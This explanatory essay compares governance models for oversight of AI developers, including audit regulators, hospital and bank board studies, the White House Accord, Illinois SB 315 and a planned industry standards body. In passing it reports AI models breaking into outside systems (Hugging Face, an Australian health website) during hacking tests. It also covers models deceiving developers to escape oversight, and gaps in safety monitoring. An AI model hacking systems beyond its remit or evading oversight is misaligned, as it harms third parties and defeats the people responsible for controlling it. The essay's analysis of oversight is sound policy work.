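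For 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by about 9%, to roughly $362 million, and the chair's salary by about half. Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart* that Vanich was due to leave in July after 17 years at the PCAOB. Experienced technical staff like her matter more at a board where most members cannot do the technical work. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

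The board had also postponed a new standard on audit firms' quality control by a year, to December 2026. Under that standard, the largest firms must appoint at least one person from outside the firm to assess important judgements about their quality controls. This oversight would be in addition to the PCAOB's inspections.

The board still enforces its rules. On 30 September 2026 a federal court ruled in its favour against two anonymous auditors who had challenged disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units to strengthen its investigations (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). One unit will deal with the global audit networks, and another is called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney,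 June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

The limit of two accountants has stayed in force throughout. It keeps the profession from taking a majority of the seats, and the levy keeps companies from withholding the board's funding. Neither protects the board from the SEC, which appoints and removes its members and approves its budget and rules. Some political control is reasonable, since someone must be able to correct a regulator that wastes money or treats firms unfairly. But a new administration can replace most of the board within a year, and the inspectors will then work for people with different ideas about how strict to be.

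## What studies of hospital and bank boards show about expertise and independence

Hospitals, banks and other companies each have their own board, so researchers can compare boards with many experts or outsiders to boards with few. They can't do this with American audit firms, which all answer to one regulator. English hospitals with more doctors on their boards tended to get better ratings. American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. Economists have also modelled why adding outsiders can leave a board less informed.

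### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

The directors of an American company advise the chief executive and can overrule the chief executive's plans. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that does both jobs. The chief executive knows which options are open to the company, and part-time directors may be able to investigate only the options they hear about. A chief executive who tells them more gets better advice, but also makes it easier for them to step in.

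The chief executive in the model wants a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also enjoys being in charge. More independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive, because their careers don't depend on that person. Adams and Ferreira derive the chance that the board overrules the chief executive:

- informed board: *I* × (*u* + *g*²)
- uninformed board: *I* × *g*²

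Here *I* is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, *g* is the distance between the chief executive's favourite project and the best one, and *u* is the uncertainty the chief executive still has after hearing the board's advice. An informed board gains more from taking over because it can remove that uncertainty as well as the bias.

Sharing information therefore raises the chance of being overruled by *I* × *u*. If being in charge is worth *b* to the chief executive, he or she shares only when

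value of the advice ≥ *I* × *u* × (*b* − *u*)

The last *u* is included because a well-informed board at least chooses a better project when it takes over. If the chief executive values control enough, the right-hand side increases as the board becomes more independent, and above some level of independence the chief executive tells the board nothing.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chief executive wants to make a bad decision. A fully independent board would stop it 80% of the time if it had the facts and 20% of the time if it did not. Both chances fall in proportion to the board's independence. The chief executive gains 3 points from the board's advice and loses 10 if overruled.

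| Independence | Expected cost of sharing the facts | Does the chief executive share? | Chance of catching the bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | Yes | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3 | Yes, just | 40% |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | No | 12% |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | No | 15% |
| 1 | 6 | No | 20% |

The board does best at a moderate level of independence. Just above that level, the chief executive stops sharing information, and the board's chance of catching the bad decision drops from 40% to 12%. The chance rises slowly as independence increases further, but a fully independent board without that information does no better than an informed board with a quarter of its independence.

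This happens only because the board relies on the chief executive for its facts. If staff or inspectors gave the fully independent board the facts half of the time, whatever the chief executive wanted, it would catch 50% of bad decisions, which is better than any result in the table. With these numbers, full independence works best once the board can learn the facts for itself more than a third of the time. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that company law will not improve boards enough by making them more independent unless it also gives directors better access to information.

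Expertise can help in the same way. If the board's advice were worth 6 points instead of 3, the chief executive would share the facts even with a fully independent board, which would then catch 80% of bad decisions. Lay members who have no useful advice to offer don't give managers this reason to share the facts.

A company can also have different people do the advising and the supervising, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, the chief executive speaks freely to the advisers because they pass nothing on, and the supervisors can be fully independent without making the advice worse. But the supervisors may know very little, so this arrangement is better than a single board only when the chief executive cares a lot about staying in control. An AI developer would face the same choice if it asked one group of outside experts both to help design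 its safety tests and to vote on its releases.

The model leaves out much of what matters for safety. It defines the best project as the one that earns shareholders the most, and it doesn't include harm to people outside the company. It also assumes that directors cannot punish a chief executive for withholding information, because they may not know that anything was withheld. Helen Toner's testimony that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from social media is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that managers kept quiet because the board was independent.

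Boumosleh and Reeb (2009) argue in *Inside directors, managerial competition* that other managers with seats on the board can inform the outside directors directly, so the chief executive no longer controls what the outsiders hear. They report that companies with a larger share of such insiders paid their chief executives less and gave them less influence, though the benefit shrank as the number of insiders grew. An outside board at an AI developer might get some of this benefit by hearing regularly from the head of testing without the chief executive in the room.

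### When insiders should decide

Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, ask whether insiders or outsiders should have the final say. In their model, insiders know one fact that bears on the decision, and outsiders can learn another if they put in the effort. Insiders want to choose something larger than is best, for instance a bigger company than its owners need. Each side knows the other may slant its reports, so the reports are vague. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size.

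Suppose the fact that insiders know is a number that could lie anywhere in a range 12 units wide. Outsiders who guessed it would lose 12 on average. If the insiders aimed 2 units too high, they would give a vague report, and outsiders who relied on it would lose 7. Letting the insiders decide would reduce the loss to 4, so the outsiders should delegate. If the insiders aimed 4 units too high, delegating would lead to a loss of 16, and their reports would contain no information. The outsiders should then decide for themselves, even though they would be guessing.

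Harris and Raviv find that shareholders generally do better with outsiders in control when insiders' and outsiders' information is about equally important. Insiders should have control when their information matters much more, which Harris and Raviv expect to be common in high-technology start-ups. An AI developer resembles such a company because its staff know far more about an unreleased model than any director could. But the outsiders in Harris and Raviv's analysis represent shareholders. If an outside board represented the public, its aims might differ much more from the insiders', which would usually strengthen the case for outside control.

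Harris and Raviv also discuss an experiment by Gillette and colleagues that is encouraging for lay boards. Insiders knew whether a project was good but wanted every project to go ahead. Outsiders knew nothing about the project but could veto it. The average project lost money. In the vast majority of cases, the boards accepted only the good projects. A veto can therefore be useful even to people who cannot judge a proposal, as long as refusing is a sensible default. At an AI developer, refusing would cause far greater losses than it did in an experiment.

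A larger board is not always better informed. Adding outsiders brings in more people who might study the problem, but it also gives each of them less reason to do so, because someone else may do it.

### Doctors on hospital boards

Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, studied hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), which run one or more hospitals under a board of directors. They collected every director's qualifications from annual reports and websites. Their sample has 240 yearly observations between 2006 and 2009 and covers 102 of the 169 trusts in the final year. On average, 14% of directors were doctors and 12% were nurses or other health professionals.

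The regulator rated each trust's quality from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent). Veronesi and colleagues estimated how the chance of each rating changed with the share of doctors on the board, after allowing for differences between trusts, including size, legal status and whether the trust was a teaching hospital. The table compares a board on which one director in 12 is a doctor with one on which two in 11 are.

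| Quality rating | One doctor in 12 | Two doctors in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 (excellent) | 23% | 30% |

Neither nurses on the board nor a chief executive with a clinical background made a clear difference. The share of non-executive directors, who do not work for the trust, had no significant effect either.

The ratings relied heavily on hospitals' self-assessments, and critics thought some trusts manipulated them. Veronesi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with death rates, adjusted for the patients each hospital treated. Their estimates imply that the same increase in doctors on the board went with a death rate about six points lower, on a scale where 100 is the expected number of deaths. That is a large difference for roughly one extra director to make, so part of it probably reflects other differences between the trusts.

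Most of the clinicians on these boards were executives of the trust, such as its medical director. The study is therefore evidence for having experts on a board, but not for bringing them in from outside. An AI developer could copy these boards by making its head of safety a director, which would not make the board more independent.

In a newer study, *Doctors in leadership roles*, Kirkpatrick, Altanlar and Veronesi (2023) looked at the senior management teams of almost every acute hospital trust in England from 2013 to 2017. These teams include the board and the managers who report directly to it. Every trust must have one medical director, so they compared trusts that had only one doctor on the team with trusts that had more. They adjusted for each trust's past results and for its estimated likelihood of having more than one doctor on the team, given its size, workforce and other features.

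Trusts with more than one doctor on the board scored about one point higher on patients' experience (the average was 77). Their rate of infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, was about four points lower (the average was 15). An improvement of either size would move a trust from the middle of the range past about 15% of the others. However, the comparison group, trusts with a single doctor on the board, made up only about 15% of the observations. One of the paper's statistical checks also cast doubt on the method behind the infection result.

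Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a 2017 review that rated only two of 16 quantitative studies as good and called the evidence "modest". They also warn that doctors may defend their colleagues or specialities, so that a hospital's priorities suit its most powerful medical groups. The researchers could not tell whether doctors helped by making better decisions or by persuading other doctors to carry decisions out.

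A board's attention to quality may matter as well as its membership. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, surveyed the chairs of about 1,000 American hospital boards. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of the board's two top priorities, and only a minority of boards had received training in it. Boards of high-performing hospitals were much more active on quality than boards of low-performing ones. The survey compared hospitals at one point in time, so good performance may have led boards to pay attention to quality, rather than the other way round.

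The closest evidence on safety committees is a 2009 survey of 490 American hospital chiefs by Jiang and colleagues, which Veronesi and colleagues describe. The survey linked better performance to having a board committee on quality with strong leadership from doctors. The chiefs were reporting on their own hospitals, which weakens the evidence.

Hospital directors can also observe the work directly. *Overseeing oversight*, a study of English hospital boards, received answers from 145 of 150 trusts. In about two-thirds, board members shadowed clinicians at work and reported back to the board. A director who has spent a day on a ward can check what the chief executive says about it. A lay director would learn less from watching an engineer run a safety test, but the engineer would have a chance to mention a problem.

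### Independent directors and financial experts in banks

*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial firms from 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis.

The explanation for this result is that independent boards raised more new capital from investors during the crisis. The new shares diluted existing shareholders, while lenders gained because the firm was less likely to default. A director who wanted to keep the bank alive might well have chosen to do this, but it counts as a loss in a study that measures success by share price. The study also covers only one crisis and cannot rule out that other differences between the firms explain the result.

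Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied the independent directors of American banks. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and stock-market measures. They performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The study found no evidence that powerful chief executives had chosen experts who would simply approve their plans. However, banks that already intended to take more risk might have recruited directors who understood complicated investments.

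Doctors and financial experts probably had different effects because expertise made each kind of board better at pursuing its aims, and only the hospital boards' aim was close to safety. English hospital boards were accountable for the quality of care, and regulators rated them on it. A bank's directors answer to shareholders, who keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, while lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss if it fails badly enough. Knowledge of finance helps a director see which risks are likely to pay shareholders, and before 2007 many of those risks seemed worth taking.

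### Boards also change because of results

All these comparisons are open to *reverse causation*, in which the result being studied affects its supposed cause. Suppose a company loses money for two years and its shareholders insist on new independent directors. A researcher who compares companies the next year will find outsiders on the board of the troubled firm and may wrongly conclude that they caused the losses. At hospitals, reverse causation can make experts look better than they are, if doctors prefer to join the boards of trusts that are already doing well.

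A third factor can also affect both the board and the results. In Harris and Raviv's model, for example, a company should appoint more outside directors when the information they could learn matters more, but it then loses more whenever they fail to learn it. Profits therefore fall as the number of outside directors rises, even though each company chooses the best number for itself. This may be one reason many studies of ordinary companies found no link between performance and the share of independent directors. Harris and Raviv also cite several studies that found no link between independent audit committees and fewer accounting misstatements.

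Veronesi and colleagues used two methods to check whether doctors on boards improve a hospital trust's rating or join trusts that are already doing well. First, they found that the share of doctors in one year predicted the rating in the next, although this test left them with only 138 observations. This rules out the explanation that doctors join after seeing a good rating, but they might still join trusts that they can tell are improving. The researchers also predicted the share of doctors from the chief executive's background and the population served, and used the prediction in place of the actual share. This works only if neither factor affects quality in any other way, which is doubtful, since a chief executive who is a doctor could improve care directly.

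A change in the law offers a better test, because it forces companies to alter their boards whether or not they are in trouble. After the Enron scandal, new US rules required listed companies to have more independent directors, though some companies already complied and did not have to change. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses this difference to estimate how the added outsiders affected performance. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at companies where information was hard to obtain.

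This is the strongest statistical evidence for the idea behind both models, that the value of outsiders depends on what they can find out. But it concerns profits and share prices, and the directors were ordinary businesspeople with no special powers of inspection.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

There are too few leading AI developers to study their boards in the same way, and those boards differ in so many ways that comparing them would show little about the effect of any one feature. The findings from hospitals and banks are useful only where the reasons behind them also hold at an AI company.

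AI developers are more like banks than hospitals in who gains and loses from risk. Shareholders and staff profit from an early release, while a cyberattack carried out with the model would mostly harm other people. If directors answer mainly to shareholders, adding AI experts to the board might make the company better at taking profitable risks. OpenAI's agreement with California guards against this by barring the directors of its commercial company from considering shareholders' returns when they make safety decisions.

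Outsiders added to the boards of the American companies did worst where information was hard to obtain, as it is at an AI developer. An outside board there would probably need its own investigators and a right to question staff before greater independence did much good. Investigators could also find out what a chief executive had left out, so the board would depend less on a friendly relationship with management.

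English hospital boards received annual quality ratings and infection rates that were broadly comparable across trusts. The worst harms from AI may be rare, as bank failures are, so a board could approve reckless releases for years without a bad result. Similarly, a study of American banks that ended in 2006, before the financial crisis, would have found that banks with financial experts on their boards performed slightly better.

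## Laws and proposals for outside oversight of AI developers

When new US rules made listed companies add outside directors, performance improved only where outsiders could easily learn about the business. In 2026 several governments and companies tried to make AI developers easier for outsiders to examine. Most chose hired auditors rather than a board of citizens like the one in Cambridge. The table compares one voluntary agreement, one law and three plans.

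| | Who checks | Who chooses and pays them | What they examine | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** (voluntary) | An independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board | The company | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The board committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |
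| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | An independent third party | The developer | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The state's attorney general can sue |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** (planned) | Undecided: the authority itself, or auditors it certifies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are choosing its leaders; funding undisclosed | Models before release, and reports of safety incidents | Undecided |
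| **Australia's AI Standards** (planned) | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Not yet announced | Models, safety frameworks and incidents | Penalties, with amounts still to come |
| **Protected internal safety teams** (proposed) | The company's own staff | Management appoints them with the board's approval; a reserved fund pays them | Models and safeguards | The board can overrule the chief executive |

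None of these clearly takes the choice of evaluator away from the company, which matters because few organisations can test an advanced model, and they depend on a few developers for access. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using safety as branding. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported him as saying that numerous safety groups agreed in private but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". This is one critic's account of private conversations, but a law that requires audits will send developers to the same small field to hire auditors.

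### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI. Infostart's *Trump összehívta a techóriásokat* (2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises to:

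- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
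- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* identifies the problem the external auditor is meant to solve, which is that a developer is the main judge of its own technology. But the auditor checks only whether a company's monitors operate as intended. If a company intends them to cover only models it plans to sell, an auditor could truthfully report that they were operating as intended while an unreleased model attacked another firm. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A determined auditor could still object, because the companies also promised to monitor training and to prevent hacking. But the Accord has no common auditor and no set testing method, so each company can choose an auditor who reads these promises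 narrowly.

The fourth promise changes little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board committees for safety. At Meta, an independent committee would have limited protection, because Zuckerberg holds most shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

When a reporter asked Trump whether the AI Responsibility Accord was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. That answer is less convincing because the approach is not new. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, when the models were much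 less powerful.

The Accord also names nobody to check whether a company has hired an auditor. At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee "the whole enterprise", Infostart reported. Such a committee could have become an outside board for the industry. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They are to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Their announced task is to coordinate federal policy and does not include inspecting developers.

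### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026). Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing.

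Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* sets out who has to comply. The heaviest duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things:

- how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it judges whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
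- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

OpenAI's earlier legal commitments had largely left out internal use.

The developer must then hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audits are meant to add outside verification, because California, New York and the European Union had mostly relied on documents that developers write about themselves. The Act also sets rules on access and reporting for audits, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

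The public will see only a redacted summary of the audit, but lawyers disagree about what state officials will see. Hunton describes them as receiving the same summarised and redacted report, while The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they receive the full one. With the full report, the attorney general could check whether the developer had removed trade secrets or merely embarrassing information. Without it, the state would have to trust the developer's choice of what to hide.

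TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair for some parts of a developer's framework. Two competent auditors may disagree about whether safeguards against biological weapons are "adequate", for example, but an auditor can check a promise to monitor every internal test by comparing the list of tests with the monitoring logs. Financial auditors also make judgements, but they work from detailed accounting standards that their clients did not write.

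Letting AI developers write their own frameworks is a more serious weakness than subjectivity. Precise promises are easier to audit but also easier to break, so a developer could respond to the law by promising less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and an auditor checking only compliance with the revised framework would have had no grounds to criticise the change. Illinois requires companies to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders would at least learn that a promise had been removed.

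If an audit goes badly, the attorney general can bring a civil case. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A lawsuit usually comes after a release, and a developer expecting to earn billions from a model may accept the risk. The American audit regulator has a stronger threat because it can bar a firm from auditing public companies.

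The audits also start late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. OpenAI took less than a year to go from its first model treated as High in hacking ability to its first Critical one. But a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk begins in 2027, so a company that claimed to monitor all its tests, knowing that it did not, could face a lawsuit before its first audit.

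Companies will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a controlled test to escape oversight, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The reporting period begins when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company whose staff don't share such facts with each other could therefore go weeks without reporting an incident and still not miss the deadline.

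### Qualified auditors and the power to stop a model

A legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be an auditor. California passed two measures on this problem in 2026, SB 813 on outside verification and AB 1405 on a register of auditors. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors.

Validating auditors can keep out firms that have never tested a model, but a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor on the approved list. Strict independence rules could make that list very short, because many qualified people have recently worked for a developer. Looser rules could admit an auditor like Arthur Andersen, which was fully qualified but earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Validation therefore needs to come with limits on what else an auditor sells to the developer.

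California may soon go beyond audits. On 18 November 2026, the state released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that proposes independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, Hashim and colleagues reported.

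With these powers, California could stop a dangerous model much as the federal regulator can shut down a nuclear plant. But officials would have to know when to do so. A needless shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that use the model, and an official who fears this may wait too long. The monitors could reduce both errors if they reported directly to the state and knew the company's systems well. They would do little good if they could speak only to staff the company had approved.

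Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the Accord's elements legal duties, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. It would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and set a federal minimum, which would normally leave Illinois and California free to require more.

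Australia announced a plan on 10 November to require developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. This division of roles resembles the one between the board and its inspectors at the American audit regulator. The government has not published a draft law or decided which companies the law would cover.

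Australia's plan for "mandatory" AI safeguards came after an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). An outside board in Canberra could not have responded during those three months, whoever its members were, because OpenAI had not told Australia about the break-in.

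### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would rather set common standards together than have each company write its own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

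Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

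Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, writes rules, examines firms, and fines or expels those that break them. Its members pay for it, but people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

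FINRA is much less self-governing than the word "self-regulatory" suggests. It can put a broker that defies it out of business, and a federal agency can correct it if it becomes too friendly to brokers. Hassabis had called for a body with US backing, which could have had both this enforcement power and federal oversight. The version the companies are now planning has neither. A developer that left would lose a seal of approval and some goodwill, unless a law or an insurer made membership a condition of doing business.

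**The leaders.** The working group has discussed these people, according to 李:

| Possible role | Candidate | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or chair | Sriram Krishnan | Former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration |
| Chief executive or chair | Arati Prabhakar | Former head of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Chief executive or chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state |
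| Chief executive or chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and investor |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and head of METR |
| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and government adviser on AI standards |

The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. If these people took the jobs, leaders with experience in politics and business would rely on specialists for technical judgement. The specialists have conflicts of interest. The body is meant to certify outside auditors, and METR is an outside assessor, so Barnes could advise the body that decides whether her own organisation qualifies. Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI's competitors while serving on OpenAI's safety committee. Both could step aside from particular decisions, but the field is so small that they might have to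 do so often.

The authority would support outside testing before release, standardise reports of safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises and certify auditors. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* describes planned criteria for evaluators' expertise, technical capacity and security. Developers could then no longer rely on the words "independently tested" without regard to who did the testing. Common definitions of an incident would also let executives and the public compare companies, as nuclear executives compare plants.

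The group has not decided whether the authority will test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up. The companies also have to settle how the two bodies would divide the work, who can join and what happens to a member that fails a test. They have not said how they will pay for the authority. If they pay yearly, they could cut its budget after a harsh report, as the accountants' association could with the old Public Oversight Board.

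Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Three rich companies could write safety tests that they can afford and a smaller rival cannot. Developers of openly published models, which the authority does not expect to assess at first, fear that others will write the standards without them.

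In his September essay, Amodei had asked for only a narrow exemption, so that developers could coordinate on safety. They face a real legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. But keeping the exemption narrow does not determine who benefits from a standard. A better way to address that would be to give outsiders a majority on the authority's board, as at FINRA. They could ask why a requirement cost a small company as much as a large one, even if they did not design the tests.

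Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the right skills and no loyalty to the developer, but they would also have a commercial reason to find fault, or to go easy in the hope of the same treatment. Audit firms reviewed each other for years before Enron collapsed, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, still received a clean review.

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. A developer has an incentive to make its models safe because it loses customers and reputation when they cause harm. That incentive is weakest for rare disasters, which would mostly harm people who aren't its customers.

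### Internal auditors, compliance reviews and levels of assurance

Some of these ideas began in research on corporate governance. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the guide to AI ethics boards, has proposed that developers set up an internal audit function. Its staff would check whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board, so that directors don't rely on the managers whose work they are supposed to judge.

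Internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, but unlike most outsiders, they have year-round access to its files and staff. Reporting to the board gives them some protection, and an outside auditor can check a sample of their work. The White House Accord adopts part of this idea by having its board committee receive reports from internal auditors. But it also makes the auditors responsible for seeing that problems get fixed, so they could be assessing their own repairs.

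Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois has turned much the same idea into law. Such reviews are useful because a company can otherwise break its promises without outsiders knowing, but a reviewer may find perfect compliance with a weak framework. None of OpenAI's four agreements with assessors in November 2026 covered whether the company follows its own framework.

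In 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of assurance levels for AI audits, because "audited" can describe anything from a brief look at one system to years of close inspection. A limited audit of a single system would earn the lowest level, and the highest would require continuous checks that could withstand the company's attempts to deceive the auditor. Readers could then tell that six METR researchers with an employee's access to Anthropic provide more assurance than one organisation's review of a single chapter.

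A grade can also mislead, because people may take a low level as a pass. The highest level would require methods and access that auditors do not yet have, so an accurate scale would place most developers near the bottom for some time. Companies would have little reason to pay for that result unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it.

### Protecting the safety team from the chief executive

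*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines OpenAI's internal oversight. The chief executive chose the safety advisers, and the board relied on them to warn it when the chief executive was taking too much risk. If the staff who tested models saw a danger and the advisers disagreed, the advisers could recommend doing nothing, and the board could not correct this unless the information reached it.

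Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, which can raise interest rates before an election even if the president objects. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president needs a good reason to remove them, and it pays its own way from interest on government securities. A developer could give its safety staff similar protection in three steps:

- the board would have to approve appointments, not merely be consulted about them;
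- management could not freely dismiss safety staff;
- a reserve of money, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work.

Protected staff could delay or obstruct sensible decisions, and the time and money they use would not go into products that help people. American courts have also become hostile to independent agencies because such agencies limit the president's control. The Supreme Court, for example, made members of the audit regulator easier to remove. Caputo answers that the case for protection is stronger at AI companies, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public's safety. The constitutional argument also doesn't apply to a private company's own rules.

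Caputo's proposal might have helped when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. If the company had needed the board's consent to dismiss them, directors would have seen the evidence first and could have judged whether a breach of confidentiality was the real reason. Colleagues might then have felt safer talking to outside assessors, even without learning the details.

Job security would not make the staff impartial, however. Safety researchers may own shares in the company, admire its leaders and believe that its rivals are worse. Managers who cannot dismiss the team can still leave it out of meetings or move risky work elsewhere. Caputo accepts that companies would still need outside regulation. The protected team would be most useful to an outside overseer as a source of information, because its members could describe a problem without asking the chief executive's permission.
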